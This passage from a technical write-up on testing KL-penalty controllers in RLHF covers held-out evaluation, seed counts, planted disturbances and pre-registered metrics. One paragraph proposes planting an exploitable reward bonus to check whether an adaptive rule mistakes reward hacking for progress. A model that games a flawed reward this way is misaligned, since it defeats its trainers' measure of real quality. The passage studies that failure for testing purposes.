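Quality has to be measured with something that neither loop uses. Chen and colleagues trained against a 2-billion-parameter reward model, then evaluated the results with a 7-billion-parameter reward model and a general-purpose language model. The two reward models belong to the same family and may share some errors, so the language model's evaluation is more informative. Differences in training reward did not always appear in these evaluations. Shah and colleagues also tested on problems outside the training subject, and averaged over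 32 answers per problem to reduce sampling noise.

### Seeds

Each run should contribute one value per measure to the comparison, whether it lasted 200 updates or 20,000. With five seeds per arm, a test can reliably detect a difference between arms of about twice the standard deviation across runs. Detecting a difference half that size takes about 16 seeds per arm.

Small effects take many more runs to confirm. At the spreads that Zhou and colleagues measured, confirming an advantage of 0.67 would take about 44 seeds per arm. Branching all arms from the same checkpoint reduces the noise with less compute, because the arms share their early history. A few different starting checkpoints are still necessary, since the result might depend on which one is used.

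Stability measures can be too noisy to use. Chen and colleagues report that their method cut the average step-to-step change in the PPO objective from 0.0113 to 0.0010 early in training, but the spreads they give, 0.034 and 0.013, are several times the averages.

### Deliberate disturbances

A smooth run doesn't show that a controller works, because there may have been nothing to correct. The test should introduce a known disturbance after KL has settled, for example at update 1,000 of 2,000.

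Halving the penalty in the loss, without changing the β that the controller stores, tests the inner loop. This works even when the code normalizes rewards. Drift in the fixed-β arm should eventually quadruple, by the Gaussian formula from earlier sections. The inner loop should double β and bring KL back to the target in roughly 230 updates with the PI settings discussed earlier. The best target does not change, so any permanent change the outer loop makes to the target is an error.

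Testing the outer loop requires changing how much drift is safe. One way is to add a flaw to the reward, such as a bonus for a particular phrase, and leave that bonus out of the held-out score. A sound outer rule should then tighten the target, or at least not loosen it. A rule like SAFE's would probably loosen it, because the bonus looks like rapid progress. Maity lists experiments with deliberately exploitable rewards as future work.

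The team should fix its measures before the first run:

- the root-mean-square gap between KL and its target, since a plain average can hide large swings
- the number of updates KL needs to return to within 10% of the target after a disturbance, and the overshoot on the way
- the share of updates that β and the target spend at their limits
- the number of reward crashes, under a definition chosen in advance
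- the held-out score at the end of the run

These tests are practical at SAFE's scale. Five seeds for each setting in the table of arms requires 45 runs. Maity reports 3.9 seconds per update, so a run of 2,000 updates would take 2.2 hours. (At that rate, the paper's total of 1,952 seconds covers only 500 updates.) The whole comparison would take about 98 hours on a single GPU, plus the time for held-out evaluation and for a second set of runs with the planted flaw.
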